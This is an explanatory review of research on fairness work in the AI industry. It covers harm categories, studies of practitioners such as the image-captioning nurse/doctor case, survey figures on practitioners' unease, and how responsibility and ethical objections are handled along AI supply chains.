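# Fairness work in the AI industry: why practitioners feel uneasy about their technical choices, and what tools and support they ask for

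## What fairness work is and how researchers have asked practitioners about it

Fairness work is what a team building a machine-learning product does to find out whether the product serves some groups of people worse than others, and to change it if so. Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from patterns in example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so it can serve groups differently in ways that no one intended. Fairness work involves measuring these differences, fixing them, watching for new ones after release and, often, persuading colleagues that it deserves time. Since about 2016, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who do this work. Many say they are uneasy about how much their technical choices shape society, and that they get little help in their daily work with making those choices well.

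### The team and its product

The word "practitioner" covers all the roles on a product team. A product manager decides what the product should do and what the team works on next. Data scientists and machine-learning engineers choose the data and train the model, which is the part of the software that learns. Software engineers build the rest of the software, and designers and user researchers study how people use the product. Some teams also have domain experts, or people whose whole job is gathering data.

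Practitioners work through a development pipeline: framing the problem, collecting data, training, testing, release and monitoring. Image-captioning software can illustrate these stages. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed members of a team whose software often captioned pictures of female doctors as pictures of nurses.

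*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes how image captioning systems work. A system has to describe the most salient things in a picture in one sentence, so somebody has already had to decide what counts as salient. The use developers mention most is describing images to blind and low-vision people. To build a system, a team needs pictures that already have captions. COCO, a popular public collection, holds 123,287 photographs from Flickr, each with five captions written by paid online workers. Another, Conceptual Captions, holds 3.3 million images from the web, with the descriptions that came attached to them.

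A vision model turns the picture into a numerical summary and a list of labels. A language model then writes the caption one word at a time, with each word depending on the words before it. After writing "A woman", the language model tends to choose words that often followed that phrase in its training text. If most of the women in white coats in that text were nurses, it is likely to write "nurse" even when the picture shows a doctor.

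Ordinary testing can easily miss this. The usual scores compare the machine's caption with human ones, several by counting shared runs of words, so a caption that is wrong only in the word "nurse" loses very little. The team in the 2019 study caught the problem because they had discussed beforehand what might go wrong and had tried to build a test set (the pictures they kept for checking the system) that would reveal it. They traced the error to imbalances in the training data and eventually fixed it by changing the captions' wording.

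### Fairness issues, harms and sensitive attributes

When a product manager asked what "fairness" meant, Holstein and colleagues deliberately defined fairness issues broadly, as cases where a system performs differently for different groups in a way that people may consider undesirable. For example, captioning one doctor as a nurse is an ordinary mistake, but it becomes a fairness issue if it keeps happening to women and not to men.

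The first half of that definition can be settled by counting, but the second half requires a judgement that statistics alone cannot settle. *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice*, a 2019 tutorial that Holstein, Wallach and colleagues gave with staff of the music service Spotify, gives two examples. A playlist of new music favours recent songs by design. Recommendations that under-represent certain genres also favour some artists over others, but that gap is arguably unfair.

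Researchers sort the harm into two main kinds, following a 2017 distinction by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines both. Allocative harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. The captioner's error is representational because it repeated a stereotype about who gets to be a doctor but didn't deny any woman a job.

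Real cases often involve more than one type of harm. The tutorial adds a third category, quality of service, for products that work worse for some people. It lists a hiring system that ranks women below men for technical jobs under four of its five types of harm. The captioner can harm both the people in the pictures and the blind users who rely on the text, though for the blind users a wrong caption is only a quality-of-service harm.

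Blodgett and colleagues, who surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, argue that representational harm is bad in itself, not only because it leads to allocative harm later. They found that 16% of the papers named a representational harm, such as stereotyping, alongside a more distant allocative one. Many of these justified their work by citing imagined later effects, for instance on the filtering of job applications, even when they had not measured those effects. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motivation, and four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

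Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, think older definitions of representational harm were too loose to use for measurement, and they try to distinguish it from allocative and quality-of-service harms. They say a representational harm entrenches a social hierarchy, because the output, at the moment the system produces it, cements the idea that one group ranks below another. Allocative and quality-of-service harms enact the hierarchy by distributing money, freedom or good service according to it. The researchers wrote their definitions for systems that generate text, but suggest that they could extend to other media.

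A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that a team uses to compare groups. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. They give the example of a system that approves loans, where race and gender are sensitive, while credit score and annual income are legitimate grounds for a decision. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a seemingly neutral fact can stand in for a sensitive one. A home address, for example, reveals a good deal about how poor someone is. The captioner poses a more basic difficulty, because photographs don't come labelled by gender. To compare groups, Wang and colleagues had to use labels from people who looked at the pictures and recorded the gender and skin tone they perceived.

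The doctor-and-nurse problem has persisted since 2019, though in a different form. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four small open models that can answer questions about images. The models reported gender accurately when it was visible. The researchers then showed them faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations. When asked to describe the scene, three of the four models almost always used neutral wording. But when asked to guess male or female, all four called the hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. These tests had models infer gender from occupation, whereas the 2019 error inferred occupation from gender, so they don't settle whether a current captioner would still call a female doctor a nurse. Image generators show the old stereotype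 more directly. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six of them and found that every nurse they drew was female, while five of the six drew surgeons as men at least 92% of the time.

### Asking the people who build the systems

Academic work on fairness grew quickly in the 2010s, mostly in the form of mathematical definitions and methods for satisfying them. Hardly anyone had asked practitioners whether these were useful. Holstein and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had, *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* by Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018). In late 2016, Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people who built or managed machine-learning systems for the public sector, in areas such as policing, taxation, justice and child protection. The interviewees worked in five OECD countries, not including the United States. Public bodies often forbid recording,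 so the interviewer took detailed notes and typed them up the same day.

The practitioners' accounts fitted the academic literature badly. Much of that literature assumes that the process producing the data stays the same. But a police modeller described how a tip-off had led a colleague to look into human trafficking at car washes. The force had few other reports of trafficking, so the model learned to predict it only at car washes. The modeller said they had built a model that located car washes. The practitioners were also choosing variables on ethical grounds, largely on their own, whereas the literature treats that choice as a technical matter. One tax agency's lead modeller kept an informal list of variables to leave out, including some that the law allowed. A modeller in a justice ministry left race out of a model of reoffending, despite an outside expert's advice that it predicted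 well. The data recorded convictions rather than offences, and the modeller worried that some groups might simply be more likely to be convicted.

Holstein and colleagues took the same approach to industry, where they expected the reverse problem. Public servants tend to have experience thinking about fairness but be new to machine learning, while the opposite is usually true in technology companies. The study consisted of 35 interviews and a survey.

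The first six interviews, half an hour each, were with product managers at one large technology company. The researchers asked whether fairness came up in the team's work and did not define the word unless someone asked. If a manager could recall no fairness issue, the researchers used a prompt from Veale and colleagues and asked about anything surprising or unexpected. Some managers then realised they had a relevant story. The main round covered 29 people from 19 teams at 10 companies, bringing the total to 25 teams. These interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and went through the pipeline stage by stage. At each stage, the researchers asked about specific times the team had discovered a problem and what it did next.

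After each episode, the interviewers asked people to imagine going back to that moment with a magical oracle that could answer any question, and to say what they would want to know. People asked which tools they need tend to name tools they have heard of, whereas the oracle let them name a need without first wondering whether anyone could meet it. A manager on a translation product, for example, wanted to know whether a given complaint was a symptom of something severe and, if so, to get a hundred more examples, because that would make it easier to convince colleagues. The interviewers then asked how the team currently tried to answer the same question, which often led people to notice the gap themselves.

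These interviews are limited as evidence because interviewees were recalling events, sometimes with their company's reputation in mind. The researchers also found them through personal contacts and through teams whose products had already drawn press coverage for bias, so the interviewees may care about fairness more than most practitioners do.

### How to read the survey's percentages

Holstein and colleagues used the survey to find out how common the interview themes were. They sent it to contacts at more than 40 companies and posted it in online communities. Of the 287 people who started it, they analysed responses from the 267 who completed at least one section after the opening questions about themselves. Respondents could write in their own answers, but most of the answer options came from the interviews. The survey is therefore better at measuring how common known problems are than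 at discovering new ones.

The survey's percentages are easy to misread because people saw follow-up questions only if an earlier answer made them relevant. For example, 65% said their team had some control over data, and 58% of that group said they consider fairness when collecting or curating it. That is about 38% of the whole sample (0.58 × 0.65), or roughly 100 people. The same calculation works for the survey's other follow-up questions.

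| What respondents reported | Share who saw the question | Share of those who agreed | Share of all 267 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team considers fairness when collecting or curating data | 65% | 58% | about 38% |
| Team has found potential fairness issues in its products | 63% | 49% | about 31% |
| Help in identifying relevant groups would be at least "very" useful | 80% | 62% | about 50% |
| "We have fairness metrics" is at least "very" accurate | 26% | 23% | about 6% |

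Which column to quote depends on what the reader wants to know. The 58% figure is the share of people who control data who think about fairness. The 38% figure is closer to the share of all respondents who do, but it is a minimum because some respondents never saw the question. The last row is based on only about 16 people, so it is weak evidence. The researchers' slides omit the condition in places. The tutorial gives the 62% in the third row as a share of "survey respondents", without mentioning that a fifth of them never saw the question. It also helps to separate answers about what a team does from answers about what would be useful, since respondents can call a tool useful without having to pay for it or find time to use it.

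### The 2026 review

A single study from 2019 could not support conclusions about the industry today, but there are now many others. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Only some of these are about fairness in particular, because the industry uses "responsible AI" to cover work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability together.

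The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer-science databases. They then searched databases from other fields, checking the first 300 results for each query, and followed citations backwards and forwards until they found no new papers. They included peer-reviewed papers from between 2018 and August 2025 that reported research with people who work on AI in industry. They excluded studies solely of public-sector developers, and the earliest paper in the collection dates from 2019, so Veale and colleagues' interviews are not in it. Three of the five researchers behind the 2019 study are among the review's nine authors, and all nine have published papers that met the criteria, so they were partly summarising their own work.

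The collection grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Interviews were the most common method. Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used them, with 27 participants on average, compared with 28 that used surveys and 26 that used workshops. Some papers combined methods. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments. The studies therefore report a great deal about what practitioners find hard and what they would like to have, but provide very little evidence on whether giving it to them makes a product fairer.

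## Why practitioners are uneasy about their own technical choices

When Holstein and colleagues asked practitioners about fixing fairness issues, interviewees often said they were uncomfortable that their technical choices could have major effects on society. A technical director who worked on general-purpose machine-learning tools asked, "am I in the position to define the future for society or not?" An engineer who worked on gesture recognition doubted that it was moral to seek out particular groups for extra data, even if the data would make the product fairer to them.

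The director doubted their own right to decide, while the engineer doubted whether the remedy was fair. Other interviewees worried that their product might be treating people unfairly in ways that nobody on the team had noticed. These worries call for different kinds of help. Better testing might reassure someone who fears hidden harm, but it wouldn't resolve the director's doubt about whether the decision was theirs to make.

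### The right to decide for other people

The director's argument starts from how machine learning works. The main assumption of a model, the director said, is that "the past is similar to the future". With a hiring model as an example, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model learns from records of what has already happened, and its output assumes that the same patterns will continue. If a company has mostly hired men, a model that learns from its past decisions will tend to recommend men.
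2. People act on the output, which helps to make the assumption true. The company hires more men, and next year's records look like this year's.
3. A developer who doesn't want that future has to change the output, and so has to aim at some other pattern. The records can't say which one, because they contain only the old pattern.
4. The developer is therefore picking a future for other people. Those people didn't elect the developer, and most of them don't know that anyone is choosing.

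Leaving the model alone is also a choice. A team that releases the hiring model unchanged has still decided which records to use and that past hiring is the thing to predict, and the applicants it turns away didn't elect the team either. "Nobody elected me" therefore counts against both options, so it can't justify doing nothing. But this doesn't give the director any authority. If anything, it makes the problem worse, because every option now requires authority the director doesn't have.

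The old pattern came from the decisions of a great many people, whereas the new one would come from a handful of developers. That difference matters somewhat where the old decisions were fair, but much less where they were discriminatory, which is when a team is most likely to consider changing the output.

A team can also decide not to build the system. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, lists ethical concerns among the reasons. These include effects on society such as job losses, purposes such as weapons, and harm to people during development. Dropping the hiring model would at least keep the team from adding to the problem, but it would leave the decisions with the recruiters who produced the skewed records, so applicants would still face the old pattern.

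*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) uses a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar that clarifies the director's question. It separates whether the right person holds a power from whether they use it in the right way and whether they use it for the right ends. In the paper's example, a magistrate is entitled to set someone's bail conditions and a passer-by called Joe isn't, even though Joe might set very sensible ones. The director was asking whether they were the right person to decide. A fairness metric can't answer that, since it can only help with what the power is used for. Similarly, an ethical framework could help a developer choose a better future without showing that the developer was entitled to choose it.

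Legal scholars have made a similar complaint. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argued that under the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, standards bodies, developers and providers would make far-reaching decisions about people's fundamental rights, rather than courts or legislatures. A company that makes such a decision weighs other people's rights against its own profits, and a regulator or court may later overrule the decision.

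If practitioners are uneasy because they lack the authority to set a standard, one remedy is for someone with that authority to set it. Some practitioners want this. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems. Several said that standardised oversight of the kind in the EU's law would give them a direction they lacked, and many saw regulation as more a safeguard than a limitation. Nine interviews can't show how common that view is, but a larger survey also found support for regulation. Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 British tech workers for Doteveryone, a think tank that campaigned for responsible technology, and Miller and Coldicutt (2019) reported the results in *People, Power and Technology*. The largest group of respondents thought government regulation was the most effective way to make companies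 attend to the consequences of their products. Only 2% chose a voluntary commitment, such as a Hippocratic oath for technologists.

Unlike the others, people who worked in AI put company policy ahead of regulation. A company policy would mean that no single engineer had to make the decision. But nobody elected the company either, so a policy wouldn't answer the director's question.

### The search for "CEO"

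A product manager for a web search engine told Holstein and colleagues that an image search for "CEO" had returned mostly pictures of white men, and that the team had experimented with ways to change this. In user studies, many people disliked the idea of the company "manipulating" the results and thought it unethical. The manager attributed this reaction to users seeing image search as an objective window onto society.

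The team had to choose between mirroring the present and balancing the sexes. If, hypothetically, 10% of CEOs were women and the first page had room for 20 pictures, mirroring the present would mean showing 2 women, and balancing the sexes would mean showing 10. A user who wants to see society as it is would presumably prefer the page with 2 women.

However, a search engine picks its pictures from web images that appear to go with the word "CEO", not from a list of all CEOs. Suppose only 5% of those images show women, perhaps because news sites and picture agencies favour men. If the team leaves the ranking alone, the page will show 1 woman.

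| What the team does (all numbers invented) | Women among 20 pictures |
|---|---|
| Leaves the ranking alone | 1 |
| Mirrors the present share of women among CEOs | 2 |
| Balances the sexes | 10 |

In this example, the team would have to intervene to make the page accurate, by increasing the number of women shown from 1 to 2. Someone who objects to all manipulation therefore has to accept a distorted picture. Accuracy also depends on whose CEOs the team decides to count. If women hold 10% of these jobs in one country and 25% in another, the same 20 pictures can't match both.

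The manager wanted instead to show as many types of image as possible so that everyone would find something. This argument is about usefulness and doesn't produce a number. But it covers things that counting women leaves out, since a page with 10 women and 10 men could still show only white people.

The users' reaction matters for the question of authority because asking the public seems the natural way for an unelected team to get permission. This team asked, and many users didn't give permission. But the study participants were only some of the people with a stake in the answer. A girl who never sees a woman among the pictures also has a stake, whether or not she would call the results manipulated. The story is also one manager's recollection, without figures for how many users objected or details of exactly what the researchers had shown them. It is good evidence that a fix can seem wrong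 in itself to users, but we can't use it to estimate how many would feel that way about another product.

### Doubts about whether the fix is fair

The gesture-recognition engineer worried about "targeting people based on certain aspects of their person" and didn't know how a team could do this in a way that was "even vaguely responsible".

Practitioners' unease is understandable. If a gesture recogniser often fails for people whose hands shake, for example, the team needs more recordings of such people to improve it. It has to approach them because their hands shake, and they give up time and some privacy to correct a fault they didn't cause. Payment and proper consent make this better, but the company is still singling people out for the characteristic they may least want attention drawn to. If the team decides against collecting the recordings, the same people are left with a product that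 doesn't work for them.

Elsewhere in the interview, the engineer asked for a tool that would tag data by the characteristics a team wants to be fair about and check that each tag had enough examples. Whenever the tool found a shortage, someone would have to add examples, the step that made the engineer uncomfortable.

Having the authority to decide wouldn't remove this worry, since even a parliament would have to ask whether it is fair to burden a group in order to help it. Interviewees also mentioned a practical fear that a fix will have side effects, but that is a separate concern, because the engineer would still have doubts even if the extra data worked perfectly.

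### Harms that nobody has noticed

A software engineer who worked on image classification asked Holstein and colleagues, "How do you know the unknowns that you're being unfair towards?" A web search manager said that someone on the team would suspect a bias and look for it by hand, but that the team had found many strange cases only by accident.

In the survey, 80% of respondents whose teams had not found any fairness issues suspected that there might be some they hadn't detected. That is about 26% of the whole sample (0.63 × 0.51 × 0.80, where 0.51 is the share whose teams had found none), or roughly 69 people. Of those whose teams had found none, 55%, or about 47 people, said that undetected issues "probably" or "definitely" existed.

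The survey figures show that people suspected a problem, but not whether they were worried about it. Suspicion was also reasonable for many of them, because few respondents could say that their team had fairness metrics, and a team that can't measure unfairness learns very little from not having found any. The 80% figure does show that teams without known issues did not generally believe their products were fair.

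### Criticism from outside, and the wish for something practical

Unease can come from friends, relatives and strangers as well as from the work itself. In *Critical Affects*, Su, Lazar and Irani (2021) interviewed 19 American tech workers about the "techlash", the public anger at technology companies that grew after 2016. They asked each person to draw a memorable criticism from outside the company and then discuss the drawing. They wrote up the interviews as short scenes, using pseudonyms and close paraphrase instead of direct quotes, and sent the scenes to the interviewees to check.

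One scene is about Casey, a user researcher who had worked hard to get a permanent job at a prestigious company. Within about two years, people at a conference were making faces when he told them where he worked, although some also asked him to pass on their CVs. On the morning of the interview, he had wondered at what point working there would start to feel like working for an oil company. He had thought this before, but said the researchers' invitation was part of what had brought it back, since they presumably weren't asking people at small start-ups. This is a problem for any interview study of unease, because asking participants whether their work troubles them may make them feel more troubled.

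Not everyone felt that way. Tate, a software engineer, thought the criticism was aimed at founders and senior managers, and he felt no loyalty to them. Jaime, a junior researcher, said that most of it was untrue and had become a daily joke at work. Charlie, a data scientist, had learned in the Air Force that strangers' reactions to his uniform had little to do with him. Su and colleagues recruited 15 of the 19 participants through personal contacts and limited the study to people who had spent less than ten years in their role and were not established managers. The range of reactions is therefore more informative than the number of people who had each one.

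The study is most useful on how tech workers handle criticism. Su and colleagues use the term "emotional habitus", from the sociologist Deborah Gould, for the feelings that people in a group learn to have and consider appropriate. In the companies they studied, people expected an argument to be rational, backed by data and, above all, something an engineer could act on. When Morgan, a researcher, tried to tell her colleagues about users' bad experiences, managers dismissed the stories as coming from one person, and developers asked what she wanted them to build.

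Charlie complained about friends who wanted his company to fix colonialism and capitalism. He suspected that only his resignation would have satisfied one of them. He accepted much of the criticism of machine learning, including the point that models pick up biases from their data. But criticism without a proposal didn't seem to him like real criticism, so if someone told him to stop using a data set, he wanted to hear where he should get a better one.

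Charlie is right that a team can't do much immediately about colonialism. But his test would also exclude the technical director's question, "Am I in the position to define the future for society?", which is neither a feature request nor a task anyone can complete. Su and colleagues think training plays a part, because people who have learned that problems have technical solutions, and that building is worth more than analysis, may find it hard even to consider not building something. One exception in their interviews was Emery, another user researcher, who said that her company gave people a lot of credit for stopping bad products and that she had done so several times.

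This may be related to the kind of help practitioners ask for. Several of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees wanted ethical frameworks and case studies from their own field to guide their fairness work, and 55% of survey respondents said these would be very or extremely useful. (This is a separate figure from the 55% who thought undetected issues probably or definitely existed.) From a case study about image search, a team could learn what another company tried and how users reacted, which would have helped the web search manager. It would be less useful to someone who doubts that any search company should be making the decision.

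### How common the unease is

Surveys have mostly asked questions related to this unease, such as whether people have seen a harmful decision at work or whether they think AI is good for society. The answers are useful as long as readers keep in mind what was asked.

In the Doteveryone survey, 28% of tech workers had been in a situation at work where someone made a decision about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Among those working in AI, the figure was 59%. Miller and Coldicutt at one point describe this 59% as having worked on products they felt might be harmful, which is a stronger claim than the survey question supports. The question covered decisions about design, creation or marketing, which someone else could have made. Miller and Coldicutt also don't say how many of the 1,010 respondents worked in AI, so the 59% could rest on a small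 group. The examples people gave were mostly about addictive products, unemployment, poor security and inadequate testing, rather than unfairness between groups.

These workers seem to have been concerned without being gloomy about technology. Most (81%) said that it had benefited society as a whole, but 63% wanted more opportunity to assess the effects of their products, rising to 81% among AI workers, and 78% wanted practical resources to help them do it. They mostly relied on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches. But 15% of AI workers named a lack of interest, either their own or their colleagues', as the greatest barrier to considering consequences, compared with 8% of all tech workers.

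More recent surveys of software developers find a similar mixture. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 123 of 217 practitioners (57%) said the software their organisation developed raised ethical concerns to some extent, but only 18 (8%) said it raised several. Another 88 (41%) reported none. Privacy came up repeatedly when people gave details. Ten respondents mentioned the amount of user data their company collected and stored, and five mentioned the sale or sharing of data without consent. Three said their employer was developing software for countries known for mistreating minorities. The 57% therefore measures ethical concern in general, not the share of developers who worry about fairness.

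*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) asked people how responsible they felt for the ethical implications of what they develop, and a substantial portion felt highly responsible. Most also answered positively about how decisions on responsible AI were made, so a strong sense of responsibility doesn't have to come with unease. They were less happy with their training in ethical development, and more of them gave it the lowest rating for effectiveness than the highest.

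In the newest comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public saw AI's present effect on society as negative. For the longer term, the figures were 51% and 77%. It is striking that about half of the people in a field think it does harm, but most of these practitioners were academics rather than members of product teams. Loakman and Lin combined academics and industry staff into one group of 76, after removing those who rated their own knowledge of AI too low. Before that step they had 69 academics and 33 people from industry, so at least 43 of the 76 were academics.

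The public group was unusual too. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI. They collected the answers in 2025, mainly from Europeans. Their appendix compares the results with a Pew Research Center survey of more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. In the Pew survey, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a good effect in the long term, compared with 33% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners. Both surveys found experts more optimistic than the public, so that difference is fairly secure, but whether most experts are optimistic depends a great deal on which experts are surveyed.

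People can also think AI does harm without feeling uneasy about their own part in it. A researcher might think that AI is bad for society because of misinformation, the most common concern in this survey, but have no doubts about their own work on medical images. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of the pessimists may stay in the field to steer it somewhere better. Kerry, a software engineer whom Su and colleagues interviewed, gave almost the same reason for joining a company that his brother accused of destroying democracy. He thought he could either criticise the company from outside or push it to improve from within.

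## Whose job it is to act on a concern, and what happens to those who raise one

Kerry hopes to improve his company from within, but that depends on someone there having the authority to change a product and believing it is their job to do so. Practitioners often can't say who that person is. When interviewers ask who is responsible for an AI system's effects on people, practitioners tend to name several parties and accept only limited responsibility themselves.

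### Where practitioners place responsibility

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The Australian setting is useful because about 80% of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from the United States. Orr and Davis did not define "ethics", and all 21 interviewees treated it as a critical part of their work.

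Practitioners placed much of the responsibility on whoever sets the terms of a project. One in the public sector said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, and that "is it ethical?" is too nebulous to get the same attention. Someone at a private company relied on the employer's motto to keep its products fair, but couldn't remember what the letters in the motto stood for. Another would advise clients and refuse to break the law for them, but said the decision was ultimately the clients'.

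Interviewees also assigned some responsibility to the people who use a system after its release, and to the system itself. One compared a technology provider to a gunmaker, who supplies the weapon but doesn't fire it. An academic thought that if a medical system made a fatal mistake, its developers could reply that they had done a proper safety analysis but the system was too complicated for them to have caught everything.

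Interviewees did accept the technical work in the middle as their own. One said that somebody always tells you what to do, but not how to do it. Clients rarely understand the technical choices well enough to ask about them, so practitioners make many of these choices alone, sometimes based on what they can finish in an afternoon.

This arrangement leaves the authority to decide with someone who doesn't understand the choice, while the person who does understand it doesn't think they have the authority to make it. In one interviewee's example, executives tell their data scientists to maximise clicks, and the datascientists build a model that places the company's adverts on a neo-Nazi site because visitors there click a lot. Nobody wanted to support the site, but the executives could have said which sites were off limits, or the data scientists could have asked them which sites to avoid.

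Orr and Davis interviewed only the practitioners. The clients might well have said that they had relied on the experts, and the interviews can't show whose account of a given project is right. They do show that people can take ethics seriously and still expect someone else to deal with most of it. In an earlier interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers also wanted to prevent harm but ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users. The developer who felt most personally responsible worked on healthcare and felt directly answerable for some users' well-being. The study suggests that the prospect of physical injury prompts this feeling. If so, developers may not feel it about a stereotyped caption or a skewed page of search results.

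### How responsibility moves along a supply chain

Developers usually build a system partly from other people's modules, which are self-contained pieces of software that they can use without understanding the inner workings. This saves a lot of effort, but it also means that a product may contain work by people who have never met and know nothing about each other's purposes.

Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain was responsible for dealing with it.

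One of them worked on machine translation. He took an open-source framework and some existing models, and put them together into demonstration systems that showed how fast and how accurately the software could translate. He then published these for others to build on. Suppose that a company adopts one of his demonstrations for its website, and that it turns the Turkish sentence "O bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, into "He is a doctor" every time. A user complains. (The complaint is invented, but the engineer's remarks below are real.)

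The company can see the error, but it didn't train the model and may not know how to train one. It could patch the output or look for another supplier. It might go back to the engineer and reasonably ask why nobody noticed the problem earlier.

The engineer had chosen the model and could have tried a few dozen such sentences on it. But the people he worked for cared about performance figures, and he didn't think anyone would try to prove the output biased. He expected the next engineer to know about bias already, and he held the client who deployed the service finally responsible. He said his team didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because it belonged to an open-source project.

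If the complaint ever reached the framework's developers, they could say that they had only written general tools and had not worked on translation. Each party would be describing its own module accurately, but nobody would have checked how the system translates "doctor".

Widder and Nafus noticed that people often described their own decisions as if nobody had made them. The translation engineer said the data "was taken from official available sources", although somebody had picked those sources. He didn't seem to be making excuses, since he had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be much use to ethics research.

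Engineers thought that people had more control over a system's effects the closer they worked to a product with a definite use. An academic who had developed a general method for tuning models couldn't have known all its uses, and saw nothing in it to worry about beyond what people could do with any machine learning. The technical lead at a virtual-reality company, who worked much closer to the users, knew that the company vetted its customers and that many of them worked in defence. He could have known much more about them but preferred not to. He valued having programme managers between the engineers and the customers, and said that frankly he shouldn't be part of those conversations.

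*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, points out that companies have few common standards for keeping records along the chain. Even people who want to know where a failure began or who could repair it therefore have trouble finding out, and everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else. Widder and Nafus did their interviews before the release of ChatGPT, and the chains have changed since then. Many teams now build on another company's large language model and can't inspect its training data.

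A few of the engineers did look beyond their own module. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds faces in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies whose they are. A determined customer could still have built a recognition system, but it would have taken more work. Another engineer watched the videos a client had sent for an "object tracking" project. They showed garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised the software would report them when they took a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

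### Raising a concern, and what it takes to refuse

The garment team never had to tell anyone that it objected. To find out what happens when people do object, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system someone wanted them to work on, and what they had done about those concerns. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. These people had 17 years of coding experience on average, and not all of them worked on AI.

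Few of the concerns were about fairness. Military uses came up most often (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three people wrote about making inequality worse. The study is therefore better evidence of how employers treat ethical concerns in general than of how they treat fairness concerns.

Widder and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show how common any of this is, because people with a story to tell chose to take part. One invitation appeared in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022), a post on the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow. The post urged engineers with unmet concerns to "vote with our feet" and then asked readers to fill in the survey. People who had left a job over ethics were probably more likely than others to respond, which may have tilted the sample further.

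The study does very well at following individual concerns through to their outcomes. Those outcomes depended in large part on how much a concern threatened the organisation's goals.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for lifting cranes | The company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | The client rejected a fix, and the programmer resigned |
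| A whole product | Telecoms software that an engineer suspected of helping government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless because customers already had it, and worked less |
| The organisation's purpose | Payday lending | The engineer thought that objecting would amount to asking the founders to close the business |

The insurance case is the closest to an allocative harm, although the programmer was worried about individual households and didn't compare groups. The client wanted the software to round down the coordinates of each property before checking whether it was eligible. This could place a house near a boundary on the wrong side of it. The programmer, who had once lost belongings in a flood, suggested the software answer "maybe" in such cases, so that someone could check. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened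 to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned.

Other people had more success when they left ethics out of their arguments. A machine-learning researcher was worried about a project on facial identification, which works out who is in a picture. He persuaded his managers to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by telling them that the team was too short-staffed for anything harder. The managers never had to consider whether identification was wrong, so the same proposal could return as soon as they hired more people.

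Respondents refused in several ways. A programmer assigned to help bulk email get past spam filters deliberately wrote poor code. Some asked for a different project, which kept them out of the work but didn't stop it. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered. Resigning had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Another respondent learned that the company had hired someone else, and thought it might have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job.

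Whether people felt able to refuse depended a good deal on their circumstances outside work. Respondents mentioned having savings, no debt and no dependents. One interviewee had received life insurance money after his father died and no longer needed the salary. Another knew that his parents wouldn't let him become homeless. Seniority also helped, particularly at a company with plenty of other projects. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which require an employer, must find new work very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever they can get.

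Good relations at work could make it easier or harder to raise a concern. One person felt safe to object because he trusted his client, while others found it harder to confront a friendly boss. An interviewee who worked remotely said he cared less about his manager's opinion, and that this had made it easier to speak up.

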